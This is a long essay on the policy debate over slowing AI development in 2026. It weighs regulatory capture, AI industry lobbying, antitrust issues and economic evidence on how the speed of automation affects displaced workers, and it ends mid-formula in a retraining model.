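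A drug discovered with better AI models still has to get through the regulatory process, which typically takes seven or eight years in the United States or Europe. Amodei warns that a surge of new candidates could overload the agencies. He wants them to decide now when they will accept computer simulations in place of some tests, such as certain animal toxicity studies. If such reforms cut two years from the process, patients would get a new drug a year sooner than they would without the reforms, even if a slowdown had delayed its discovery by a year. They would get it another year sooner with the reforms and no slowdown, so a slowdown would still delay treatment, but the example shows that preparation can matter more than the speed of AI.

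Slowing AI may also delay tools that would help institutions adapt. AI could help employment offices match people to vacancies, or help regulators read the documents companies send them. How much these institutions would lose depends on what is slowed. Most public agencies could do much more with the models already on sale, so slower development of new models would affect them little at first. A tax or limit on adoption would affect them immediately unless it exempted them.

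### Slow adoption and resilience

The argument about lost benefits assumes that better models quickly improve people's lives. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) doubt this in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*. They expect AI to keep improving quickly and consider it transformative, but they think its effects on society will arrive only as fast as people and organizations change. Narayanan and Kapoor's earlier essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, *AI as Normal Technology*, put AI in the same class as electricity and the internet.

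Kapoor and colleagues criticize the many AI executives who expect superintelligence to overcome every obstacle. They say some of the industry's strongest critics share that belief and so concentrate on slowing the models. They also criticize people who understand the obstacles well but use them to protect existing professions and organizations from change. As examples, they cite resistance to self-driving cars, which they say are safer than human drivers, and bans on legal advice from AI. They want to find out which obstacles are worth keeping and how to remove the rest. They accept that slowing change "can buy valuable time," but object when preserving the status quo becomes the goal.

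Their own priority is resilience, meaning society's ability to withstand harm and recover from it, which they call the most neglected defense against AI's risks. In a 2026 survey reported in the Imagining the Digital Future Center's *Hundreds of global technology experts call for resilience infrastructure and radical change*, most of the experts agreed that society needs to build resilience. The survey is evidence that experts want this, but not that governments know how to provide it.

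The history of automation supports the claim that adoption is slow. Beraja and Zorzi estimate that routine automation took 16 years to reach its halfway point. But AI took over most of the coding at the leading AI companies within four years. Programming may be unusual because a programmer can try a new tool in an afternoon and run the code to see whether it works. Kapoor and colleagues report a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks with easily checked results and on open-ended tasks. In their evaluation, expert reviewers firmly rejected the research papers that frontier AI agents produced. If this gap lasts, some occupations will have many years to adapt and others very few.

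Slow adoption also weakens the objection that slowing AI development would mean forgoing its benefits. If hospitals and employers need ten years to absorb the models of 2026, they will lose little when better ones arrive a year late. Critics of slowing the frontier who argue both that delay would do great harm and that adoption is slow anyway therefore partly undermine their own case.

### What the preparers ask for

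The best-known call for preparation is "We Must Act Now," a statement that more than 200 economists and AI researchers, including 16 Nobel laureates, published on July 13, 2026. It says that AI may become radically more powerful within ten years and could transform the economy more than the Industrial Revolution did, in far less time. The signatories ask economists, policymakers and technology leaders to study these effects and build institutions that steer AI to "complement humans." They don't ask anyone to slow down or propose a specific policy. Axios' *Top economists issue warning on AI's implications* (2026) attributes the breadth of support to this vagueness. The signatories include Paul Krugman on the left and Niall Ferguson on the right, and nearly 2,000 people had signed within days.

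John Cochrane, an economist at Stanford's Hoover Institution, objected to preparation itself. He asked why policymakers should act "before they have any idea what they're doing," and was glad that nobody had tried to steer the steam engine's development. Anton Korinek, one of the statement's organizers, had already argued in the press release that "waiting for certainty means arriving too late," because earlier technologies gave societies decades to adapt and AI may allow only a few years.

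Amodei's experience at Anthropic partly supports Cochrane. Amodei writes that when the company drew up rigid lists of safety requirements for its own future models, it found that some requirements mattered little and that the lists missed some of the biggest risks. But some kinds of preparation don't require a forecast. A program to retrain drivers as programmers does, because it could be a costly mistake if AI replaces programmers first. Wage insurance pays out only when someone has to take a lower-paid job, so a government can set it up without knowing which jobs will disappear, and it costs little if the disruption never comes.

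In June 2026, Amodei proposed wage insurance, in which the government would pay workers the difference between their old and new salaries. A driver who earned $80,000 and now earns $50,000 in a warehouse would receive $30,000 a year. He also proposed tax incentives for employers who avoid layoffs, grants for training, and better government statistics on the jobs that AI displaces. If AI permanently reduces the demand for labor, he expects a large share of workers to need long-term income support, such as a universal basic income. Taxes on the companies that benefit or on capital gains could pay for it. He would accept some waste in these programs because he expects AI's productivity gains to make up for it. According to Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI*, Anthropic's proposals went far beyond anything under serious consideration in Washington at the time.

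People who favor preparing faster have so far produced few detailed plans. Noema's *What Humanity Needs To Flourish In The Next Decade* argues that people have written detailed roadmaps for building and aligning powerful AI but little about preparing society for it. It faults Amodei for listing areas that need "reimagining" without examining what that would involve. This is a little harsh on his economic proposals, which name specific policies, but he does not say how large payments should be or how long they should last.

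### Doing both

Many people want society to prepare faster and AI to slow down. *UVA Darden Professor Helps Organize National Statement on AI and the Economy* (Buie-Moltz, 2026) reports that Korinek helped organize "We Must Act Now" while on leave from the University of Virginia to lead Anthropic's research on the economics of transformative AI. Two months later, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for frontier AI development to slow down. His June proposals also included a tax incentive for avoiding layoffs, a mild form of slowdown because it delays job displacement.

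A slower pace can make preparation more manageable. Suppose 2 million drivers each receive $30,000 a year in wage insurance for three years after losing their jobs. If they all lose their jobs at once, the program costs $60 billion a year for three years. If the losses are spread evenly over ten years, at most 600,000 drivers receive payments at any time, at a cost of at most $18 billion a year. The total is $180 billion either way, or somewhat less in the slower case because some drivers would retire first. But with slower losses, the program needs less than a third as much money and staff at its peak, and fewer drivers look for other work at the same time.

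The two approaches conflict over funding, because Amodei expects rapid growth to provide the tax revenue for income support. A slowdown would postpone some of that revenue and some of the need for support, but a government that wanted to build its programs early would have to find the money elsewhere.

Slowing AI and preparing for it also compete for political attention. Once a legislature has voted for a two-year slowdown, its members may feel that they have dealt with AI and postpone measures such as wage insurance. Supporters of both could reduce this risk by putting them in the same bill, though a larger bill would also attract more opponents.

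Preparing faster and slowing down conflict most over adoption. Amodei wants people to try AI in as many ways as possible, because he thinks that is how society will discover new kinds of jobs. A tax on AI use would discourage these experiments as well as layoffs. Slowing only the development of frontier models would let people experiment with existing ones, but employers could also use those models to replace workers. Those workers would then depend on wage insurance and other support that Congress has not yet passed.

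## The objection that delay favors organized interests and leading firms

Congress may be slow to act on wage insurance partly because the workers who would need it are scattered, which makes it hard for them to lobby. Large companies and established professions don't have this problem. Some critics therefore expect a slowdown in AI to benefit groups that are already organized, even if its supporters want to help everyone else.

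### Why small groups win

The economist Mancur Olson explained the difficulty in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965). A person who joins a campaign pays the full cost of taking part but gets only a share of what it wins, and she would get that share anyway if other people won without her. Suppose that success is worth V to the whole group, that one member's share of it is s, and that her contribution costs c and raises the chance of success by p. If she considers only her own interest, she contributes when

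s × V × p > c

A rule that keeps new competitors out of a market might be worth $1 billion to the five companies already there and cost 200 million consumers $2 billion. Each company would gain $200 million, so it would spend $10 million on lobbying if that raised the chance of getting the rule by more than 5 percentage points. Each consumer would lose $10, and a letter to Congress would almost certainly change nothing, so few would write, even though consumers together would lose twice as much as the companies would gain.

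Olson thought large groups organize mainly when they can either compel members to pay or offer them something extra. Where the law allows it, unions collect dues from everyone in a workplace, and medical associations attract doctors with journals and help in malpractice suits.

George Stigler applied similar reasoning to government in *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971). He argued that an industry usually acquires regulation and designs it for its own benefit rather than the public's, because a government, unlike a private cartel, can forbid new rivals to enter. One of his examples was the truck weight limits that Texas and Louisiana had in the 1930s. The limits depended on how many railroad stations a truck served, which would not have mattered if they were meant to protect the roads. A truck could carry 14,000 pounds if it served only one station, but only 7,000 if it served two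 or more and so competed with the railroad.

Economists now call this regulatory capture, the bending of regulation to serve the firms it is meant to control. But Sam Peltzman, Stigler's colleague at Chicago, argued in 1976 that politicians seldom give one group everything it wants, because at some point angering everyone else would lose them more votes than the group can supply. Organized groups have an advantage, but they can still lose. Between 1978 and 1980, Congress opened airlines and trucking to competition over the objections of most large carriers and the Teamsters union.

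The advantage probably grows with the length of the process, because a salaried lobbyist can keep attending meetings on a draft rule after a truck driver who took a day off for the first one has gone back to work. *A Bias Towards Business?* (Yackee and Yackee, 2006) examined about 30 American regulations and almost 1,700 public comments on them. Agencies tended to change their final rules as businesses asked, but not as other commenters asked. This evidence suggests that business would have better access throughout a longer rule-making process.

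Delaying the rules is different from delaying the technology. In July 2025 the heads of more than 40 European companies, including Airbus and the AI developer Mistral, asked the European Commission to suspend parts of the AI Act for two years. The EU later postponed its rules on high-risk systems by 16 months, which gave organized companies more time to use AI without those rules. If AI had to wait until the rules were finished, the same companies would have wanted the Commission to hurry, and businesses that fear competition from AI would have had a reason to prolong the talks. A slowdown changes which organized groups benefit from a slow legislature, so its supporters can't assume that a deadline tied to a new law will arrive quickly.

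### Who gains from delay

Critics most often name the leading AI companies as the beneficiaries of delay. A limit on frontier models could preserve these companies' lead, depending on its design. Suppose the best model scores 100 on some scale and a newcomer's model scores 70. If a government lets every developer improve by only five points a year, the newcomer never catches up. If it restrains only models that score 100 or more, the newcomer can close the gap while the leader waits. If it instead requires every developer to spend $20 million a year on audits, a company with $50 billion in revenue can easily afford it, but one with $30 million will probably shut down.

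Older industries gain from limits on adoption, roughly as Stigler's railroads gained from limits on trucks. An insurer with thousands of clerks would benefit if a new competitor that ran mostly on AI had to wait three years for permission to sell policies. The clerks would also benefit for a while, but the insurer's customers would pay higher premiums.

Licensed professions and strong unions gain when a slowdown applies to their own work. In August 2025, with the support of the state's association of social workers, Illinois banned the use of AI to provide therapy but let licensed therapists use it for administrative tasks. The ban has a good safety argument, since a chatbot can harm someone in a crisis, but it also protects the therapists' market. Bruce Yandle, a former Federal Trade Commission economist, called such alliances "bootleggers and Baptists," because both groups favored closing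 liquor stores on Sundays. The Baptists made the moral case for closing them, and the bootleggers profited by selling whiskey while they were closed. A rule is not necessarily bad because a profession profits from it, but that profit helps explain why therapists got such a rule and call-center workers did not.

Unorganized workers and companies that don't exist yet have the least influence over rules that delay AI. A customer service agent whose occupation isn't protected still pays more for services from protected occupations. People who would have started a company and hired her may never learn which rule stopped them.

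### The dockworkers' contract

On October 1, 2024, about 45,000 members of the International Longshoremen's Association went on strike at ports from Maine to Texas for higher pay and protection from automated cranes and gates. They went back to work after three days with a promise of raises of about 62% over six years, and continued to negotiate over automation. The contract they ratified in February 2025, with almost 99% voting in favor, bars fully automated terminals until 2030. Employers may bring in some semi-automated cranes but must add union jobs when they do.

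The union won because the dockworkers could stop a large part of American trade. Analysts at JPMorgan estimated that the strike cost the economy roughly $4 billion to $5 billion a day, or about $100,000 a day for each striker. Donald Trump, then president-elect, publicly took the union's side that December and said the savings from automation were not worth the harm to workers. In September 2026 he dismissed warnings about AI safety as a "hoax," according to *AI's slowdown fight isn't just tech's problem, it's every employer's* (Dunham, 2026).

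Few workers have this kind of power. In 2024 about 6% of private-sector employees in the United States belonged to a union, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics. Nearly 3 million Americans work as customer service representatives, many times the number of dockworkers. Language models can already do much of their work, so if the representatives all went on strike for three days, some employers would try using the models instead.

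The dockworkers, like the truck drivers in Dimon's example, had a reasonable claim to notice, but a strong claim is not enough to win a slowdown. This one went to a group that could demand it, and shippers and their customers paid for it without having a say in the negotiations. A slowdown that Congress passed for all occupations would be fairer, but organized groups would still have the best chance of shaping its exemptions.

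### What privacy law did to competition

The best evidence on whether regulation of a digital industry protects its leaders comes from the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU privacy law that took effect in May 2018. In *Privacy and Market Concentration* (2023), Garrett Johnson, Scott Shriver and Samuel Goldberg followed more than 27,000 popular websites and the outside companies that supply them with advertising, visitor statistics and other services. A week after the law took effect, the websites were using 15% fewer of these suppliers.

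Smaller suppliers lost the most. Economists measure concentration by squaring each company's market share and adding the results, which gives 1 for a monopoly and 0.2 for five equal companies. By this measure, concentration among the suppliers rose 17%, mostly because Google and Facebook gained share. Christian Peukert and colleagues (2022), in *Regulatory Spillovers and Data Governance*, tracked 110,000 websites for 18 months and found that Google lost business along with the other suppliers, but less than they did.

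Newcomers did worse in another market. Rebecca Janssen and colleagues studied 4.1 million apps in Google's store for *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps* (2022). They estimate that the law drove out about a third of available apps and that new app launches fell by half in the following months. Many of the apps that disappeared had few users, but nobody can tell which of the apps that were never launched would have become popular.

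These studies give critics of a slowdown some support, with two reservations. Johnson and his coauthors found that both the fall in suppliers and the rise in concentration had faded overall by the end of 2018, although the change lasted in advertising, where regulators were paying the most attention. The GDPR also imposed duties on companies that handle personal data rather than delaying a technology, so it is a better guide to how audits and licenses would affect small AI developers than to the effects of a speed limit.

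Google and Facebook had also lobbied against strict privacy rules. They gained an advantage over their rivals anyway, because a website that has to check its suppliers would rather check two large ones than ten small ones. Leading companies can therefore benefit from a regulation they neither wrote nor wanted. Similarly, AI regulation could entrench Anthropic even if Amodei's reasons for wanting it are entirely sincere.

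### The AI industry's money

AI companies spend heavily on politics, but they don't all want the same thing. Stan (2026) reports in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* that super PACs spent $79 million of AI money across 68 House and Senate seats in the 2026 elections. Super PACs can raise and spend unlimited sums on campaigns as long as they don't coordinate with candidates. The larger of two rival networks, Leading the Future, started in August 2025 with about $100 million and wants light regulation and a single national rulebook that overrides state laws. Its largest donors include the investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, who gave $25 million each, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife. The other network, Public First, wants stronger safeguards and has significant backing from Anthropic.

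*AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) found that the two networks put $50.7 million into the primaries, including $21.3 million into a Manhattan congressional race. One candidate in that race, Alex Bores, had helped write New York's AI safety law. By Stan's slightly different count, Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million opposing him and Public First spent about $15 million supporting him. Bores lost to Micah Lasher, who had also campaigned on AI safety.

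After that the networks pulled back from competitive races. Sledge calculated in late October that only 5% of their direct spending had gone to contested general elections. Leading the Future's affiliates did spend $4.8 million to help Darline Graham, a Republican running for the Senate in South Carolina, but she lost to an opponent who called her "Data Center Darline." Sam Altman had already said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

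These results count against the simplest form of the objection. Leading the Future, the larger network, wants light regulation, not a slowdown, and it gained little from its spending. Bores lost, but to another candidate who had campaigned on AI safety, and Graham, the network's biggest bet in a competitive general election, was defeated. Voters also rejected data centers in nearly every local measure. Olson's theory can account for the data center votes, because the people who live beside a proposed site are a small group with a lot to lose. They are also an organized interest, and they benefit from a slower build-out.

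But capture usually happens in the parts of politics that voters watch less closely than elections. James O'Donnell reported in *MIT Technology Review* in January 2025 that OpenAI spent $1.76 million lobbying the federal government in 2024, almost seven times as much as the year before. Anthropic spent $720,000, and Meta more than $24 million. Those sums are small next to the election spending, and they pay for meetings about the wording of bills that most voters will never read.

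### Sacks and the charge of capture

The best-known critic of the AI companies' calls for a slowdown is David Sacks, a venture capitalist who was the White House's adviser on AI and cryptocurrency until March 2026 and still leads the president's council of science advisers. When Amodei and Altman called for a slower pace in September, Sacks told them to go ahead, since their companies are the frontier. But he objected to what they asked for in return, and wrote that they should stop pretending the government must suspend antitrust law "so you can form a cartel" (Constantin, 2026, *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down*). He would rather have courts hold companies liable for harm from their products than have officials approve new models.

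Sacks's more detailed argument concerns the size of the companies that the rules would cover. In October he warned that a safety bill written by Anthropic was circulating in Congress, and that it would treat any model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOPs (arithmetic operations) as a frontier system. 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026) reports that he allowed that some of the ideas could be reasonable for "true frontier companies," but expected the bill to cover much of Silicon Valley in time. The leading models use about 10²⁷ FLOPs, a hundred times the threshold, according to EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026).

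A rough calculation suggests he has a point. A single Nvidia H100, a common AI chip, performs about 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second during training, so 10²⁵ operations take about 7 million hours of one chip's time. At a rental price of $2 an hour, that costs $14 million, which a well-funded startup can afford. 10²⁷ operations cost $1.4 billion, which very few companies can pay. Chips also get cheaper, so a fixed threshold covers more companies every year.

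Sacks repeated the charge after Amodei outlined a law for frontier developers on November 30. *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) reports that he called the required assessments and audits "fixed costs that big labs can absorb" but that small companies customizing models for business could not. It also includes safety advocates' answer that small models can be dangerous too, especially those that anyone can download and modify. That answer justifies covering some small developers, but not charging them as much as Anthropic. A law could raise the threshold as chips improve or have the government pay for small companies' audits. If Anthropic opposed such changes, Sacks's accusation would look much stronger.

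Sacks also doubts that METR, the evaluation group Amodei wants to put inside the laboratories, is independent. The Patriot Post's *Against AI Regulatory Capture* (2026) quotes a post in which he describes it as "intertwined with Anthropic's investors and staff." METR is funded by donations and takes no payment from the companies for its evaluations, though they give it free access to their models. Close social ties can make an inspector more lenient even without payment, so what METR publishes is a better test of its independence than how it is funded.

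The critics of capture belong to organized interests too. Sacks has made a career of investing in startups, which would gain from lighter rules. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, reaches a suspicion similar to Sacks's from the opposite political direction. He wants regulation and agrees with Amodei that a commercial race makes AI more dangerous, but he points out that Anthropic is winning the race it proposes to slow, and asks whether the industry should police itself at all.

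### The subscribers' lawsuit

On September 18, six days after Amodei's first essay, subscribers to AI chatbots sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Elon Musk's SpaceXAI. According to the Associated Press' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown* (2026), they allege that the companies' leaders made an illegal agreement among competitors by publicly supporting a slower pace of AI development. Amodei had asked the government for a narrow antitrust waiver for safety talks, while Altman had said that safety work did not need to wait for one.

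The suit rests on ordinary antitrust economics. Companies that compete on quality give customers better products for the same money. If they agree to improve more slowly, each saves on research without losing customers to the others, and subscribers pay the same price for a worse product than competition would have produced. Subscribers are the kind of large, scattered group that Olson expected to stay silent. Antitrust law helps them by tripling a successful plaintiff's damages, which makes small losses worth a lawyer's time.

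The plaintiffs have to show an agreement. American courts generally do not infer one merely because competitors act alike, and several executives praising the same essay is weak evidence. A precedent also favors the companies. In the 1950s a group of eastern railroads ran a publicity campaign against trucking, and Pennsylvania's governor vetoed a bill that would have allowed trucks to carry heavier loads. The truckers sued. In 1961 the Supreme Court ruled, in *Eastern Railroad Presidents Conference v. Noerr Motor Freight*, that antitrust law does not forbid competitors to lobby together for a law, even if they want it to hurt a rival.

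The leading AI companies can therefore safely ask Congress to slow everyone down, but they take a legal risk if they agree among themselves to slow down. This weakens Sacks's advice to slow down voluntarily, because the subscribers accuse the four companies of having an agreement with one another. The legal risk also gives the companies a respectable reason to prefer regulation, whatever its effect on startups.

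### Anthropic's own pace

Anthropic sped up its AI development in the year before its chief executive called for a slowdown. The company invited METR to examine its internal data from mid-August to late October 2026. Chan and Huamani (2026) report in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* that METR found Anthropic improving its models about twice as fast as a year earlier. Anthropic appeared to have made as much progress on benchmarks in one year as in the previous two. METR ruled out extra computing power as the cause and thought the most likely explanation was that Anthropic's AI was helping to build its successors.

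METR attached several warnings to this estimate. The faster progress may apply only to tasks that a computer can grade, Anthropic's redactions kept some figures out of the published report, and METR's researchers disagreed on some points. METR still concluded that Anthropic's public risk report understated the acceleration. The finding was awkward for Anthropic, which was about to sell shares to the public, and it is some evidence that METR will criticize the company it supposedly serves.

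The finding is less damning than it sounds because most of the year that METR measured came before Amodei's September essay. The report shows how fast Anthropic was moving when he gave his advice, but it can't show that he ignored it. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei admits to a tension in Anthropic's strategy: a leading company has more influence over how others behave, "but being ahead also accelerates the field." He says Anthropic has several times given up revenue or much of its lead to act on its principles.

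Since September, Anthropic has postponed releases and delayed the start of training for its next model by six weeks. If the delay stopped all progress for six weeks in a year, a company moving twice as fast as before would still average almost 1.8 times its old speed. Researchers keep working during such a delay, so the actual effect is smaller. The delay does set back a company in a race, but too little to show that Anthropic would accept a pace that let competitors overtake it.

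### The reply that speed also favors the powerful

Supporters of a slowdown can accept most of the objection and answer that the present pace favors leading firms even more. Suppose a competitor needs three months to work out how the leading company built a model and to match it. If capabilities double every year, the leader's models are about 19% better. If they double every six months, the lead is about 41%. Faster progress therefore increases the advantage of a short head start, and the head start itself can lengthen if the leader's AI does more of its research than the follower's AI does. A slowdown that applied to every company might narrow the gaps between them, even if it left their order unchanged.

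That holds if the follower is behind because it still has more to learn. A follower that can't afford enough chips will benefit from more time only if it can use that time to raise money.

Speed also weakens the institutions that might restrain the leading firms. Amodei compares politicians dealing with AI to Treebeard, the talking tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who needs a full day to greet another tree. Eleven weeks after his September essay, Congress had passed no new law, and the companies had signed only a voluntary accord at the White House. Scheuerman argues that fast change shifts power to the executive branch, and his account applies to corporate executives as well. A company that grows rich before the legislature takes up AI has more to spend on lobbyists when it does.

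Olson's reasoning supports the case for slowing AI as much as it supports the critics. A company that slows down alone bears the whole cost but shares the benefit with everybody, so each keeps going even if all would prefer to slow. Employers who adopt AI are in the same position. Anna Tavis, who teaches human capital management at New York University, told Dunham that for a single employer to freeze its use of AI "is basically surrender," and that only the government can bind all employers at once. A market without rules also favors the organized over the unorganized, because it lets the companies that gain most from speed set the pace.

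The reply does not justify every slowdown, because a badly designed law could raise startups' costs and still let the leading firms pull ahead. The fixed costs of regulation can protect those firms, and so can a fast race in which their advantages compound.

### Evidence that would separate the two effects

Better data could show which effect is larger. If rules protect the leaders, fewer new developers should appear after a law takes effect, and the drop should be steepest just above the law's size threshold. A cluster of models just below 10²⁵ FLOPs would suggest that companies were limiting training compute to avoid the cost of complying. Researchers could compare places that adopted the rules with places that did not, as they did for the GDPR, but the comparison would be rough because AI companies sell worldwide.

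If speed protects the leaders, the gap between the best model and the tenth best should grow when the frontier moves quickly and shrink when it stalls. One small test is whether Anthropic's competitors gained customers and ground in 2026 while export controls kept its newest models off the market for several weeks. That episode alone would prove little, but a dozen like it would be informative.

Investors' reactions may also help test this objection, now that Anthropic's shares trade publicly. If investors expect regulation to shut out competitors, the shares should rise on news that makes a strict law more likely, and startups should find it harder to raise money. The investment firm Wedbush expected Amodei's November essay to have little near-term effect on Anthropic's revenue, according to EconoTimes, but that forecast doesn't cover what a law would be worth to the company in five years.

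The most useful evidence on whether delay favors organized workers would be a list of the occupations that receive protection from AI. Economists could compare it with how many jobs each occupation stands to lose and how many of its members belong to a union or hold a license. If the delays mainly protect workers such as dockworkers and therapists, while customer service agents get no protection, the critics are right about who benefits from slowing adoption.

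## How much the speed of automation harms workers

Both sides accept that automation can hurt the workers it displaces. They disagree about whether the same amount of automation hurts workers more when it happens faster. If it does, a slowdown would prevent some of the harm; otherwise, it would only postpone the harm.

Nobody has been able to run the ideal test, which would automate the same jobs over four years in one country and over fifteen in another, then compare the workers. Economists have instead studied what happened to workers after past shocks, and built models in which they can change the speed of automation and hold everything else fixed.

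### Chinese imports

Losing a factory job to Chinese competition is much like losing it to a machine, and economists have studied it in more detail. In *The China Syndrome* (2013), David Autor, David Dorn and Gordon Hanson divided the United States into 722 commuting zones, areas where most people both live and work. They compared zones that made the goods China was beginning to export with zones that did not. Imports from China could also have risen because American factories were failing for other reasons, so the economists used China's exports to other rich countries to predict how hard each zone would be hit. They attributed about a quarter of the fall in American manufacturing employment between 1990 and 2007 to Chinese competition.

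*Places versus people* (Autor, Dorn and colleagues, 2025) used government records that follow individual workers from 2000 to 2019, and found that the exposed zones recovered but their workers, on average, did not. Economists had expected displaced workers to change industries or move away, which would have spread the losses thinly across the country. After 2010 the exposed zones gained more jobs than they had lost, mostly in lower-paying services such as restaurants, shops, schools and local medical care. Most of these jobs went to young adults and to immigrants taking their first American jobs, and few went to the former factory workers.

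The study estimates the effect on a zone whose exposure was one standard deviation higher, or moderately harder hit than average. Among people who had worked in manufacturing in 2000, this exposure cut the share employed by 2010 by about one percentage point. By 2019 most of that gap had closed, but the share still in local manufacturing was 1.2 points lower and the share in other local work was 2.5 points higher. Exposed workers were also 1.6 points less likely to have taken a job in another zone, the opposite of what economists had expected. The lowest-paid third lost the most, while the employment rate of the highest-paid third had almost recovered. Most of the exposed workers neither regained their full earnings nor left the labor market, and Autor and colleagues describe them as people who "age in place."

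These results show that workers adjust slowly, but they do not isolate the effect of speed, because all the zones faced the shock over the same years. They can also support arguments for or against slowing AI. A few more years of notice may not help a machinist who cannot find equally good work in nineteen years. But the zones recovered through people who had never worked in the lost factories, and a slower shock would have let more older workers retire, and more young people choose other work, before the jobs disappeared.

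Research on layoffs offers a better hint about speed. Steven Davis and Till von Wachter (2011) followed American men who had lost their jobs in mass layoffs. The men lost earnings worth about 1.4 years of their former pay if national unemployment was below 6% at the time, and about 2.8 years' worth if it was above 8%. Competition from other job seekers may explain only part of the difference, because recessions also reduce the number of vacancies, which automation need not do.

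### Telephone operators

Automation has rarely been as sudden as it was at the telephone exchange. In 1920 the American telephone industry employed about 135,000 operators, nearly all of them women, who connected calls by plugging wires into switchboards. Over the next two decades AT&T, the dominant telephone company, replaced most local operators with dial telephones and mechanical switches, one city at a time. The final changeover in each city took a few minutes.

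In *Answering the Call of Automation*, Feigenbaum and Gross (2024) compared cities that switched to dial telephone service before 1940 with cities that did not. The timing depended mainly on population, and much of the remaining variation was due to chance. Lawrence, Massachusetts, got dial service in 1924, while Lowell, a similar manufacturing town ten miles away, waited until 1939. The study covers 2,846 cities with up to 100,000 inhabitants, 261 of which switched by 1940. Women usually changed their names when they married, so Feigenbaum and Gross used family trees from a genealogy website to find more than 27,000 telephone operators in the next census. They compared these operators with working women of similar age and background from the same neighborhoods.

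After a city switched, the number of young women there who worked as operators fell by 50–80%. Ten years later, operators who had been over 25 were about 7 percentage points less likely to have any job than their peers in cities that had not switched. The effect on younger operators was smaller and less certain. Operators who kept working were more likely to be in lower-paying occupations. But girls who reached working age after the change were just as likely to find work as before, often as secretaries or in restaurants. Most of the new secretarial jobs were in industries that had not previously employed secretaries.

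The operators had some warning, because preparing an exchange for automation usually took two or three years. Telephone companies also asked local businesses to help find work for the women. Many would have left anyway. AT&T memos mention turnover of up to 40% a year, and at that rate only about a third of the original operators would have remained after a two-year preparation. Older women who had made a career of the job probably left much less often, which may be why automation hurt them most.

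The case shows that abrupt automation can do lasting harm to experienced workers without harming those who come after them. But the switch was abrupt only within each city and took decades nationally. In AT&T's system, 32% of telephones had dials by 1930 and 60% by 1940, and the last exchange switched in 1978. Feigenbaum and Gross argue in *Organizational and Economic Obstacles to Automation* that the switch took so long because the operators' work was tied to almost everything else AT&T did, so the company had to reorganize before the machines were useful. The number of operators in the industry kept rising until at least 1930, and employers in each city had to absorb only that city's operators. The harm to employment also seems to have been greater where demand was weak during the Great Depression. If every city had switched in the same year, the operators would probably have found it harder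 to get other work, but the data cannot show how much harder.

### Whether retraining works

Extra time helps workers more if they can use it to learn another job, but the evidence on whether retraining helps is mixed. In 2018 the economist Benjamin Hyman studied Trade Adjustment Assistance, the program for American workers displaced by imports, by comparing applicants whose cases went to lenient officials with those whose cases went to strict ones. Workers who got into the program earned about $50,000 more over the following ten years, although by the end of that period they no longer earned more each year. The research firm Mathematica ran a large randomized trial of the main federal training program and found that offering job seekers paid training in addition to counseling had not raised their earnings after 30 months.

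*How Retrainable Are AI-Exposed Workers?* (Hyman et al., 2025) compared people who trained through federal programs with similar people who received only help with their job search. Training raised the earnings of workers from AI-exposed occupations, but by about a quarter less than it raised those of other workers. People who trained for jobs that involve a lot of AI gained less than those who chose more general courses.

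A program that helps a few people find work may be less effective for many, because a participant can take a job that someone else would have got. Bruno Crépon and colleagues (2013) tested this in France by varying the share of young graduates who received job-search help across 235 local areas. The graduates who got help found stable jobs sooner, but partly at the expense of those who did not, especially where jobs were scarce. This supports the claim that speed does harm, since faster automation puts more people in competition for the same openings.

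### When similar jobs disappear together

New technology tends to affect similar occupations at the same time, which makes it harder for workers to escape the harm by moving to a similar job. A data analyst could move to market research without much retraining, but AI can do much of that work too. In *The Labor Market Incidence of New Technologies* (2025), Yale economist Tianyu Fan rated 306 occupations by the cognitive, manual and interpersonal skills they require, and had ChatGPT judge which of 19,200 tasks automation or AI could do. He then used American data from 1980 to 2010 to estimate how readily people move between more and less similar occupations. He found that changing occupation lets workers recover only about 20% of the wages they lose to automation.

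Fan also simulated a gradual transition and a rapid one. In the gradual transition, which follows the automation of routine work since 1985, movement between occupations absorbs about two-thirds of the change in demand for workers. In the rapid transition, AI reaches the same scale by 2030, and the labor market absorbs less than a third of the change at first. Wages in the affected occupations fall sharply.

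The simulations compare gradual older automation with rapid AI, so they vary the technology as well as the speed, but the difference in technology probably does not explain the result. Fan finds that cognitive skills carry over between occupations more easily than manual ones, so AI should be easier to adjust to at the same speed. A bigger problem is that the two-thirds figure covers several decades of adjustment, while the one-third figure covers the beginning, when any workforce that changes occupations slowly would look worse. Even the gradual transition opened wage gaps of up to 50% between the most and least exposed occupations.

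The simulation is therefore fairly good evidence that rapid AI would cause steeper wage losses for some years, but weaker evidence that it would leave workers permanently worse off, because they might catch up later. Speed would do permanent harm only if something irreversible happened to workers in the meantime.

### A retraining queue with a ceiling

In *Too fast to adjust* (2026), Eduardo Levy Yeyati, an economist at the Universidad Torcuato Di Tella in Buenos Aires and the Inter-American Development Bank, builds a model in which the same jobs disappear at either of two speeds. Displaced workers join a queue for retraining and new jobs, but some leave the labor force for good, giving up both work and the search for it.

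Adoption follows an S-shaped curve:

da/dt = κa(1 − a)

Here a is the share of the automatable work that employers have already automated, and κ sets the speed of adoption. Adoption is slow at first because few firms have started, fastest at the halfway point, and slow again when little is left to automate. Levy Yeyati assumes that AI will eventually do 35% of all work and that employers have already automated a tenth of that. That leaves 31.5% of the workforce to displace, whatever the speed. The share of the workforce displaced each year peaks at 0.35 × κ/4, which is 2.6% when κ is 0.3 and 8.75% when κ is 1.

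The number of workers who successfully move to new jobs each year is

M = Z(1 − e^(−ρU/Z))

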